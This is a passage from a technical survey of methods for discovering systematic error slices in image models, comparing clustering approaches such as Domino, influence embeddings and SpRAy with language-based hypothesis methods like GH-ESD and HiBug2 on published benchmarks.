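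Suppose both percentages described the same 1,000 slices, so that Domino found 360 and correctly named 350. If it found all 350 slices that it correctly named, the naming step failed on only 10 of the 360. But if only 200 slices were both found and correctly named, the naming step failed on 160, and the other 150 correct names came from imprecise groups. Measuring how often the naming step fails requires the share of *found* slices that were also correctly named, which neither percentage gives.

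Domino's top-ranked phrase was the right name in 34.7 per cent of settings for rare slices, 41.0 for correlation slices and 39.0 for noisy labels, so the 35 per cent in the paper's summary is at the low end. The right name was among the top ten phrases in 57.4, 55.4 and 48.7 per cent of settings respectively, so a person who reads all ten and looks at the images could recover many names that the first phrase misses. These results apply to slices that have a common name. A group of photographs from one faulty camera would still get a top-ranked phrase, because Domino always returns the best match on its list, however poor.

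*CB-SLICE* passed one of its own groups, made up of misclassified women, to Domino's naming step, which returned "man". The wrong name did not change the group, so anyone who looks at the pictures can reject the name.

Newer methods keep this order but use a stronger model to name the groups. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) embeds the test images, subtracts the average embedding of each image's class so that the surroundings count for more than the main object, and clusters what remains. A vision-language model then describes a collage from each cluster in five words, ranked by importance. In the city's case, subtracting the class average would not help group the tinted photographs, because it shifts the embedding of every bicycle photograph by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

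Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a plain-language account of Domino, reports that the method loses more before the naming step than during it. Domino still misses over 60 per cent of the coherent slices, although in some of these apparent failures it may have found a different weakness that the researchers had not planted.

### Choosing the space

Clustering CLIP embeddings uses no captions, but CLIP was trained on captions, so the clustering can still miss some of the errors that a language-based audit misses.

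Domino's developers tested how much the choice of embedding matters. With simulated predictions on photographs, CLIP embeddings achieved a precision at 10 of 0.570, about 9 points higher than embeddings from BiT, an encoder trained without captions. With real trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the target classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. Those activations came much closer on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a property has to represent it. With simulated predictions on X-rays and brain recordings, embeddings trained with text were ahead by 7 and 17 points, respectively.

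These results support CLIP as a default, but they come from named slices, where learning from text should help most. The equal scores of CLIP and BiT are more encouraging for unnamed properties, since they suggest that captions are often unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues replaced CLIP with an encoder trained on ImageNet's class labels, MCSD still found low-accuracy groups of faces, and the groups were only slightly less compact.

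Wang, Adebayo and colleagues instead take the embedding from the target's training. They define a coherent group as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason", meaning that the same training examples pushed the target towards them. The *influence* of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ estimates how much the loss on $z$ would change if the target were retrained without $z'$:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

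The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ responds to small changes in the target's parameters, and $H$ describes how the loss curves as they change. Calculating the influence of every training example on every test image would give each image a list of numbers as long as the training set. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues compress this list into an *influence embedding*, typically of 100 numbers, so that the dot product of two embeddings gives the approximate influence. They then cluster the embeddings with K-means.

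The formula is easiest to interpret if only the target's last layer counts. Ignoring $H$, the similarity of two test images is then

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their last-layer representations, $y$ and $y'$ mark the correct classes and $p$ and $p'$ are the predicted probabilities. Suppose the target gives two photographs of bicycles a 20 and a 30 per cent chance of containing one. The first factor is $0.8\times0.7+0.8\times0.7=1.12$. If the second photograph instead gets 95 per cent, the factor is only 0.08. Two errors of the same kind therefore attract each other 14 times as strongly as an error and a confident success, without an exponent like $\gamma$ to tune.

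Wang, Adebayo and colleagues report that, on the photographs in dcbench, influence embeddings had a precision at 10 of 0.65 for rare slices (Domino scored 0.40), 0.55 for correlation slices (0.45) and 0.67 for noisy labels (0.60). These figures can't be compared with MCSD's because Domino's scores differ between the two studies. On SpotCheck, influence embeddings recovered 91 per cent of the planted failures, more than any other method tested, but 15 per cent of the groups they returned matched no planted failure, compared with 7 per cent for Domino and PlaneSpot.

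This space can group images that neither a person nor CLIP would rate as similar. One ImageNet group contained vine snakes and analogue clocks that the target had misclassified. The training images that contributed most to those errors all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes. Someone who saw only the misclassified images might well have dismissed the group as meaningless.

A test on X-rays of children's hands illustrates the same point. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group, but left the test images unchanged. Each time, the clustering found a group of errors in that age group. Nothing visible in those test images would explain the errors, because the images were alike in lacking the mark. The explanation was that about 80 per cent of the most harmful training images had the mark. An audit that uses influence embeddings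 should therefore show people the most harmful training images alongside each group.

### What grouping costs

All of these methods need a validation set with correct answers, separate from the training data, because a network usually makes too few errors on data it has already learned. The set must also contain enough examples of the failure to form a group. If the city's faulty camera contributed two photographs instead of 100, no embedding would make them a convincing group. Influence embeddings also require the training data and access to the target's parameters. Domino needs only the target's predictions, so it can audit a model available only through an online service.

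Someone has to choose the group size. D'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the data. They found the smallest groups too selective to show a pattern and the largest too inclusive, so they settled on 2 per cent for images and 5 per cent for other data. Yu and colleagues found something similar for MCSD on blond faces. A group limited to 0.5 per cent of the data had a compactness of 1.00, compared with 8.09 at 5 per cent. At 30 per cent the group was still compact, but the target's accuracy on it had risen to 67.7 per cent, not far below the overall 76.4 per cent.

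Group size also affects how serious a failure looks. Plumb and colleagues warn that if a method selects errors, a model that is right on 90 per cent of a group can appear to be wrong on all of it. With a 5 per cent limit, the city would get a group of 50 photographs. Even if it contained all 30 tinted misses and 20 tinted successes, the miss rate would appear to be 60 per cent, twice the camera's true rate. After identifying the tint, the city would have to collect every tinted photograph, including those outside the group, and measure the rate again.

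The number of groups is also usually chosen by rule of thumb. Domino fits 25 by default, and MCSD finds one at a time, removing each group before searching for the next. *CB-SLICE* warns that reviewing even a moderate number takes a lot of time, and that some groups are just noise. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues offer a way to reduce the work. The user sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy, and the program keeps splitting groups until they meet both conditions or become too small. On 5,000 ImageNet images, requiring each group to have at least 25 images and at most 40 per cent accuracy produced 25 groups, so someone still had to examine 954 images or a sample of them.

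Computation is cheap by comparison. Yu and colleagues timed four methods on the CelebA validation images, in seconds:

| | 3,056 blond faces | 16,811 other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| PlaneSpot | 7.1 | 45.3 |
| Spotlight | 16.8 | 93.0 |
| MCSD | 39.1 | 171.0 |

The slowest method took three and a half minutes for 19,867 images, while Kim and colleagues needed half an hour to caption the same number. The comparison is rough because the hardware may have differed and these times appear to exclude the time spent computing the embeddings. Influence embeddings take more computation. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues ran 500 rounds of calculations on the training data to approximate $H^{-1}$, sometimes using only a few layers and a subset of the data to keep this manageable.

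Some groups still remain unexplained. D'Eon and colleagues call their results on chest X-rays ambiguous. On product reviews, they couldn't easily find patterns by reading the highest-weighted examples, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each group. From one list, they found that the group contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier, trained only on English, consistently rated as negative. Word lists don't work for photographs, so someone has to look for what the images in a group have in common and may see a pattern that isn't there.

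## Clustering maps of what the model looked at

Attribution maps show what influenced the target's answer, which can make it easier to see what a group of photographs has in common. A program can also use the maps to form the groups. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

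SpRAy sorts all the images of a class by how the target reached its answer, so it doesn't need the target to make errors on the validation data, as the slice-discovery methods that group errors do. It can reveal that a target relies on a spurious feature even when that feature consistently leads to the right answer.

### From a decision to a plot

SpRAy begins with a *relevance map* for each image, usually from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the target's output score for a class and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to it, then unit $i$ receives

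$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For example, a unit with relevance 6 that got contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output score.

The next step is to shrink the maps, which speeds up the calculation and makes small shifts in position matter less. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applies SpRAy to brain scans, reduces them to a resolution of 2 millimetres. SpRAy then measures the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for instance with

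$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $S$ is the table of all similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the groups can be read from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

Suppose four identical maps highlight a bicycle's wheels, two identical maps highlight a street sign, and the similarity between a wheel map and a sign map is 0.05. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.12, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of well-separated groups, so the jump from 0.12 to 1, called an *eigengap*, indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.12 has one value for all the wheel maps and another for both sign maps.

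An image's entries in the first few eigenvectors form its *spectral embedding*, a short list of numbers that replaces thousands of pixels. An ordinary clustering algorithm can group these lists. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also plots them in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep similar items close together, so that people can inspect them.

The method uses no words up to this point. A person then looks at the images and maps in each cluster and judges whether the target uses a sensible feature, such as wheels, or a spurious one.

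### The horse and the tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag in a corner, and the classifier relied on it. When they cut out the tag, the classifier was much less likely to label the picture "horse". Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

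Individual relevance maps first revealed the tag. SpRAy then sorted the horse pictures into four groups, in which the classifier relied on different features: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright picture, or a tag in a wide picture. The tag appears in two groups because SpRAy compares maps location by location, and the tag's position differs between upright and wide pictures.

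A less famous result from the same work is better evidence for clustering. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes of a second classifier, a neural network, without noticing a problem. SpRAy then showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and in one cluster the network was relying on the edges of the picture. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, which a captioner would have little reason to mention. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

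### Ten unusual images among 500

The horse tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in many pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They used five datasets, each with two classes and a known confounder:

- **Squares:** artificial images of a dark or bright square, where the confounder is the brightness of the background.
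- **CelebA Smiling:** faces that are smiling or not, where the confounder is the opacity of a watermark added to every picture.
- **CelebA Blond:** people with blond or other hair, where the confounder is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of healthy or cancerous tissue, where the confounder is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at an early or later stage of growth, where the confounder is their size.

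Each of the first four datasets had 1,000 images, 500 per class, and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of one class had one form of the confounder and 98 per cent of the other class had the opposite form, so each class had 490 typical images and ten unusual ones. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this 98-to-2 split, and the other was divided evenly. Follicles had 1,507 images, and Delzer and Bender kept its natural, milder imbalance.

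These conditions show why auditors might want a method that doesn't depend on errors. On symmetric Squares, the classifier was right on 97.5 per cent of its 200 validation images, which leaves five errors to cluster. On a test set with equal numbers from every group, its accuracy was 51.1 per cent, barely better than guessing.

Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to label every image by its form of the confounder, because several methods for repairing a classifier need such labels. The table shows how well this worked for the small groups, each of which actually had ten members.

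| Dataset and class | Images in the group found | Correctly labelled | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Squares symmetric, bright squares | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Squares asymmetric, bright squares | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| Smiling symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Smiling asymmetric | no usable labels | – | – |
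| Camelyon17 symmetric, healthy | no usable labels | – | – |
| Camelyon17 symmetric, cancerous | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17 asymmetric, cancerous | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Blond, both versions | no usable labels | – | – |

The larger groups in Squares were at least 98.4 per cent correct. In the evenly divided class of Camelyon17, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the two groups were 71.3 and 64.5 per cent correct. The four groups in Follicles ranged from 63.4 to 96.5 per cent correct, but the study gives two incompatible sets of sizes for them, so these figures are less certain.

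Background brightness is simple and fills most of the picture, whereas gender combines many features, such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape, and had no single pattern in the relevance maps. The poor result for the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, since the horse tag was also a kind of watermark. But every picture in their dataset had a watermark, which varied only in opacity, on a continuous scale.

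The 20 per cent figure is less discouraging for an audit than for labelling. The 30 images in that group included six of the ten that SpRAy was meant to find. One in five images in the group had a bold watermark, compared with one in 50 of the faces that weren't smiling. Someone comparing the group with the rest of the class could notice the difference, although Delzer and Bender didn't test whether anyone would.

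Rough labels can also be good enough to repair a network. One method, which removes the confounder's direction from the network's internal representation, raised accuracy on symmetric Smiling from 51.3 to 64.6 per cent with SpRAy's labels and to 65.9 per cent with the correct ones. Another method was more sensitive to labelling errors, reaching 57.0 per cent with SpRAy's labels and 68.7 per cent with the correct ones.

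### Why people succeeded where the algorithms failed

Delzer and Bender made all the labels in the table by drawing cluster boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots of the spectral embedding, using a program called ViRelAy. They also tried four clustering algorithms, which almost never produced usable labels. For the bright squares in symmetric Squares, the hand-drawn clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly. DBSCAN, which builds clusters outwards from densely packed points, gave an acceptable result, but the other three algorithms did badly.

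Delzer and Bender suspect that the extreme difference in group size was to blame. For K-means, a simple calculation shows how this could happen. K-means chooses clusters that minimise the total squared distance between the points and the centre of their cluster. Suppose 490 points are spread evenly along a line of length $w$, and ten more sit together at a distance $d$ from the middle of that line. If K-means has to make two clusters, it can separate the ten or cut the large group roughly in half. Separating them leaves a total of

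$$490\cdot\frac{w^2}{12} \approx 40.8\,w^2$$

Cutting the large group in the middle and putting the ten with the nearer half leaves about

$$490\cdot\frac{w^2}{48} + 9.6\left(d-\frac{w}{4}\right)^2$$

If $d$ equals $w$, the second total is only 15.6 $w^2$, so K-means cuts the large group, even though a gap of half that group's length separates it from the ten points. It separates the ten points only once $d$ is a little more than $2w$. It would separate two groups of 250, each of length $w$, as soon as they stopped overlapping. A person looking at the plot sees the gap at once, however many points are on each side.

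However, Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for, and some of the acceptable clusters appeared only after extensive tuning. They doubt that someone who didn't know what the confounder was, or that there was one, could get the same results. Their results show that the embedding often contained information about the confounder, but not that an auditor without their prior knowledge would have found it.

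Automatic clustering has worked elsewhere. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clustered relevance maps without human help, used the groups to retrain classifiers, and measured percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group. Its test datasets included Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, and CelebA, where the task is again to classify hair colour with gender as the confounder.

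| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 76.8 | 41.1 |
| Retrained with groups from ordinary features | 91.7 | 83.3 |
| Retrained with groups from relevance maps | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Retrained with the true groups | 92.1 | 86.9 |

On Waterbirds, K-means worked as well as spectral clustering. These results don't contradict Delzer and Bender's, because Chakraborty and colleagues used the standard, much larger versions of the datasets and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also measured whether the groups helped with retraining, and retraining may not require very accurate labels.

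The table also shows that relevance maps were only about one point better than ordinary features. The advantage was much larger when pictures of cars had two confounders, the background and a nearby object. When both were unusual for the type of car, the original classifier's accuracy fell by 69.0 points. Retraining reduced the drop to 63.4 points with groups from ordinary features and to 30.7 points with groups from relevance maps.

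### Features that nobody had planted

In two of Delzer and Bender's datasets, SpRAy grouped the images by something they hadn't intended to study. A few of the tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them, and in the symmetric version of Camelyon17, all of these images happened to be in the healthy class. The bar produced a conspicuous cluster. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the colour cast in that class, so the table has no labels for that class. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

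These results are encouraging for an open-ended audit because nobody had proposed either feature. The features may also have been real weaknesses, since both probably correlated with the class label by chance in such small samples. But Delzer and Bender had no labels for the features and didn't measure whether they caused errors. Pasting the bar onto cancerous tissue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto the Ferrari, would have tested this directly.

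The black bar also shows how a conspicuous feature can distract an auditor from a more important one. The colour cast affected the whole dataset and greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, but an auditor who found the bar first might have reported it and stopped. Auditors can guard against this by setting aside the images in a cluster they have explained and running the analysis again, although with only ten unusual images in a class, the second run might still find nothing.

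### Looking inside the network

A pixel relevance map works best for a feature that stays in one place, but a ruler beside a skin lesion can appear anywhere in the picture, and a colour cast has no location. SpRAy can instead use the relevance of units in an inner layer, some of which may respond to rulers or colours wherever they occur.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared clustering pixel maps with clustering relevances from an inner layer, using a network that detects melanoma. For the inner layer, they kept only the highest relevance in each channel, a set of units that detect the same pattern at different positions, and so discarded the location. Clustering the pixel maps revealed a group of pictures in which the microscope had left a black circle around the lesion, but pictures with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. The pictures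 with rulers formed a distinct cluster when the inner-layer relevances were used.

They also worked with images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and recordings of heart activity. The four datasets had between 10,662 and 28,878 samples. In separate tests, they added an artefact to some samples of one class in each dataset and trained a network on the altered data. They then added the artefact to every test sample to measure how much the network relied on it. The results for the three image datasets, in per cent, come from the same type of network.

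| Artefact | Share of the class with it in training | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy with the artefact on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation microscope circle, skin lesions | 20 | 87 | 28 |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 10 | 97 | 60 |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 10 | 81 | 42 |

SpRAy produced a clear cluster for each of these artefacts. The brightness result is the most relevant to the city's faulty camera, because brightness, like a green tint, affects the whole picture and has no outline. Inspecting individual units in the network did not reveal the brightness artefact. But Pahde and colleagues don't report how many images in each cluster had the artefact, so nobody can compare the quality of their clusters with Delzer and Bender's.

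Pahde and colleagues made the brightness a clue that the network could use, and a relevance map shows what a network uses. The tint, however, may just make bicycles harder to recognise. In that case, the maps for the tinted photographs might show only weak evidence for a bicycle, much like the maps for photographs taken at night.

An artefact can also be too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart recordings in one class. These recordings formed a coherent cluster, but it looked like normal behaviour because it contained so much of the class. An auditor who examined only the outliers would have missed it.

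### What the inspection costs

SpRAy requires access to the target's internal calculations, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through an online service. The type of network also matters. Pahde and colleagues found the brightened X-rays in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, but they say such models lack reliable relevance methods of this kind.

With access to the model, the most important decision is which layer to use. Delzer and Bender got much clearer groups for Squares from layer 6 than from layer 12, which is near the output. For the other datasets, layers near the output usually worked best. They found no dependable way to choose the layer in advance. The appearance of the relevance maps was a poor guide, since clear maps often led to poor clusters on the face images and worse-looking maps often led to good clusters on Squares.

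They also had to choose how to process the maps, how many eigenvectors to keep and how to draw the plots. UMAP separated groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the large group into several, which could suggest differences that don't matter. They recommend looking at several plots together.

Delzer and Bender don't report how many hours this took or how many promising clusters turned out to mean nothing. Twelve layers, three ways of processing the maps and three embedding sizes give 108 embeddings for one class. At two minutes per plot, looking at one plot of each embedding would take 3.6 hours, not counting the time spent opening the images in a cluster. With so many plots, some will probably contain an apparent group by chance.

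Pahde and colleagues reduce the work that remains once someone has recognised a few images with a ruler. A simple classifier learns which direction in the network's inner layer corresponds to rulers, and a program ranks all the other images along it, so that people can check the highest-ranked ones first. The method found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed, but someone still has to work out what the initial images have in common before it can begin.

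## Word-based hypotheses and clusters compared on the same errors

After a clustering method finds a group, someone still has to work out what its members have in common. A language-first method avoids this step because each group starts from a description. The strongest results for this approach come from *SliceLens*, by a team at Apple (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team first described the method in December 2025 and renamed it GH-ESD (Grounded Hypothesis-Driven Error Slice Discovery) when they revised the paper. They also built a benchmark, GESD, to compare methods on the same errors.

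GH-ESD is mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. A detector may find fourteen cars in a photograph and miss a fifteenth, so GH-ESD examines regions of an image instead of whole images.

### From a guess to a verified slice

Some hypotheses come from a language model's general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". It also lists broader attributes to explore, such as occlusion (when something partly hides the object).

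Other hypotheses come from the images. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images, focusing on the listed attributes. The language model then extracts attribute values from these descriptions, such as "by a person" or "by a car", and turns them into phrases like "bicycle obscured by a person". This can reveal combinations that the language model didn't propose, but only for attributes it had already listed.

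For the city's bicycle detector, the language model might well propose colour casts, because its instructions mention image quality and camera conditions. A vision-language model would then have to recognise the faint green tint, and Goyal and colleagues found such models unreliable at recognising mild distortions.

To match a hypothesis $h$ to a region $u$, GH-ESD asks a smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the region fits the description. The model has to answer yes or no, and the matching score comes from the raw values $z$ that it assigns to the two words:

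$$c^{(h)}(u)=\frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})}+e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the two values are equal and 0.88 when "yes" is ahead by 2. On part of the benchmark, the formula gave a mean average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model stated a number and 0.18 when it could also answer "not sure".

The last step is to verify the hypothesis. If being behind a person really causes a detector to miss bicycles, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger. GH-ESD tests this as follows:

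1. Keep the regions with a matching score above 0.5 and sort them by score.
2. Slide a window along the sorted list, ignoring any window with too few regions (fewer than five, for example).
3. In each window, fit a straight line that predicts the target's error $\ell(u)$ from the matching score.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2:

$$\text{Trend}(h)=\max_{w}\;\text{slope}_w\big(c^{(h)}(u),\,\ell(u)\big)>0.2$$

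A slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by 2 percentage points when the score rises by 0.1. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed the test, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

Taking the steepest slope makes the test easy to pass by chance if the windows are small. Suppose a window contains five regions with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the target is wrong only on the last. The fitted slope is then 20, a hundred times the threshold. The windows in the experiments were probably much larger, since the steepest slope for "faces partially hidden by objects" was 1.32.

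The test can also reject a real failure. A detector might miss 60 per cent of the bicycles behind a person and 10 per cent of the others. If every bicycle behind a person scores above 0.8 and the error rate is the same throughout that range, the line is flat, so the test rejects the slice. A simple threshold on the error rate would keep it. Such cases can't have been very common on GESD, because the trend test beat error-rate thresholds by an average of 3.7 per cent on F1. A version based on rank correlation did about as well (0.78, against 0.77 for the slope), and its results were stable after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

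That correction matters because an audit that tests many hypotheses will find some convincing patterns by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a stricter procedure. They start with a fixed list of yes/no properties and measure how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each one. They then shuffle the yes/no labels to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. A property whose difference is larger than that must also show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on examples set aside beforehand.

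This strictness makes real differences hard to confirm in small samples. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, the procedure confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4 per cent of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points to be confirmed about 80 per cent of the time.

The city's tint would be much easier to confirm, provided that someone proposes it and can tell which photographs have it. The city has 1,000 photographs, and the miss rates are 30 per cent for tinted photographs and 5 per cent for the rest. If the city set half of the photographs aside, including 50 tinted ones, the expected difference would be 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.6.

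### The detection benchmark

GESD has about 12,100 images from three public collections of everyday scenes, driving scenes and faces. Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on these images. Three senior computer-vision researchers studied the pooled errors and defined slices such as "closed umbrella missed", 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours, or nearly 36 per slice, checking objects against these definitions and correcting the objects' outlines. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions for objects outside the slices with the correct answers, so the only remaining errors were in the slices.

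The main word-based competitor was *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which has a multimodal language model propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, with a fixed list of tags for each attribute. The language model tags every image, and a program searches for combinations of tags on which the target does badly. Twenty attributes with four tags each already give 72,960 combinations of three tags. Adding a tag to a combination can't increase the number of images that match it, so the program saves time by skipping any combination with fewer than ten images and all longer combinations that contain it.

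The clustering method was FACTS (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023), designed to find spurious correlations in image classification. It first trains a classifier under a strong penalty on large weights, so that the classifier relies heavily on the easiest cue, such as a blue sky for aeroplanes. The classifier then confidently misclassifies images that go against the cue, such as aeroplanes on the ground. FACTS sorts the images in each class into groups with a mixture model similar to Domino's, using CLIP embeddings and the biased classifier's outputs.

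The table shows the precision of the five, ten and twenty highest-ranked members of the best-matching group, averaged over the 21 detection slices.

| | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

At ten, GH-ESD finds one more correct region per slice than HiBug2. In the first version of the paper, its lead over the best competitor was 0.42, because Zhang and colleagues had compared it only with FACTS and HiBug2's predecessor, HiBug. To their credit, they later added HiBug2, a stronger competitor, and ran it with a newer language model than its developers had used.

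Precision at 10 also understates GH-ESD's advantage, because it favours methods that return many groups. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices and GH-ESD returned 102. Suppose a tenth of all regions belong to a true slice and a method ranks them at random. The chance that at least one group has five or more correct regions in its top ten is 15 per cent with 102 groups and over 99 per cent with 3,666.

HiBug2's larger number of slices also means more reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that 74 per cent of GH-ESD's slices matched a true slice in meaning, compared with 36 per cent of HiBug2's. About 27 of GH-ESD's slices and 2,350 of HiBug2's therefore had no match. At half a minute per description, reading all of them would take 51 minutes for GH-ESD and over 30 hours for HiBug2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may be somewhat biased in their favour.

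A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is right. For the slice "person in the car missed", GH-ESD's best match was "out of focus person", with a precision of 0.9. On the segmentation errors, it also scored 0.9 when it described partly hidden aeroplanes with badly drawn outlines as "airplanes with custom paint jobs". Taken literally, both descriptions are as misleading as Bias-to-Text's "window" for frosted photographs. The first result may be partly due to the removal of other errors, which left people in cars as the only missed people in the detection data.

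For one slice, Zhang and colleagues did test whether the description helps repair the model. They used GH-ESD to find images in a training set that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person", then gave those images more weight in retraining. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. But the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was five times as high in the weighted version, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

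### Why FACTS did so badly

FACTS works on whole images, so Zhang and colleagues counted an image as an error if any box in it was wrong. A street scene with fourteen detected cars and one missed car therefore counted as an error. An embedding of the whole scene mostly represents the street and the other cars, so it reveals little about why the detector missed that one.

When Zhang and colleagues gave GH-ESD the same handicap, making it judge whole images for "faces partially hidden by objects", its precision fell from 0.80 to 0.60. That is only one slice, and FACTS trailed by 0.45 overall, so the handicap may not explain the whole gap. FACTS also looks only for spurious correlations, whereas many GESD slices, such as blurred faces, are simply difficult. The score of 0.28 therefore shows that FACTS transfers poorly to object detection, but it is much weaker evidence about clustering in general.

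Clustering did much better on whole images. The next table shows the precision at 10 that *GH-ESD* lists for three collections with known spurious correlations. In NICO++, six kinds of subject (such as birds and plants) appear in six contexts (such as grass and water), and each context appears with one subject 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the time. LADDER is the method of Ghosh and colleagues.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75 | NICO++ 90 | NICO++ 95 |
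|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clusters first** | | | | | |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| **Words first** | | | | | |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Both clustering methods beat Bias-to-Text and LADDER on Waterbirds and CelebA, and FACTS also beat LADDER on NICO++. GH-ESD matched the clustering methods on Waterbirds and beat them on the other datasets.

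Small differences on CelebA mean little. In the test by Yenamandra and colleagues, CelebA has only one true slice, blond men, so the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 amounts to one photograph. Most of the scores also come from the methods' original papers, not from a new test on the same classifiers. *ViG-Bias* (2024), which adds visual explanations to FACTS and Bias-to-Text, gives ordinary FACTS a score of 1.00 on CelebA, not 0.90.

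The NICO++ results have a more serious problem, because Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the language model named all six contexts (dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water). Of the 36 possible combinations of a subject and a context, 30 are true slices, so the language model had very little to discover. The Waterbirds instructions described the images as birds cut out of photographs and placed on different backgrounds, which is also a strong hint. FACTS received no such information. GH-ESD's scores show that a vision-language model can find the members of a slice when it has the right description, but they're weak evidence that a language model would have proposed that description unaided.

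*CB-SLICE*, by other researchers, compares Domino and HiBug2 on the same classifiers. The CelebA task here was to classify gender, MetaShift shows cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and MNIST-Sum shows pairs of handwritten digits. The last two columns give the share of all images in the matching group that belonged to the true slice.

| | Domino, top 10 | HiBug2, top 10 | Domino, whole group | HiBug2, whole group |
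|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

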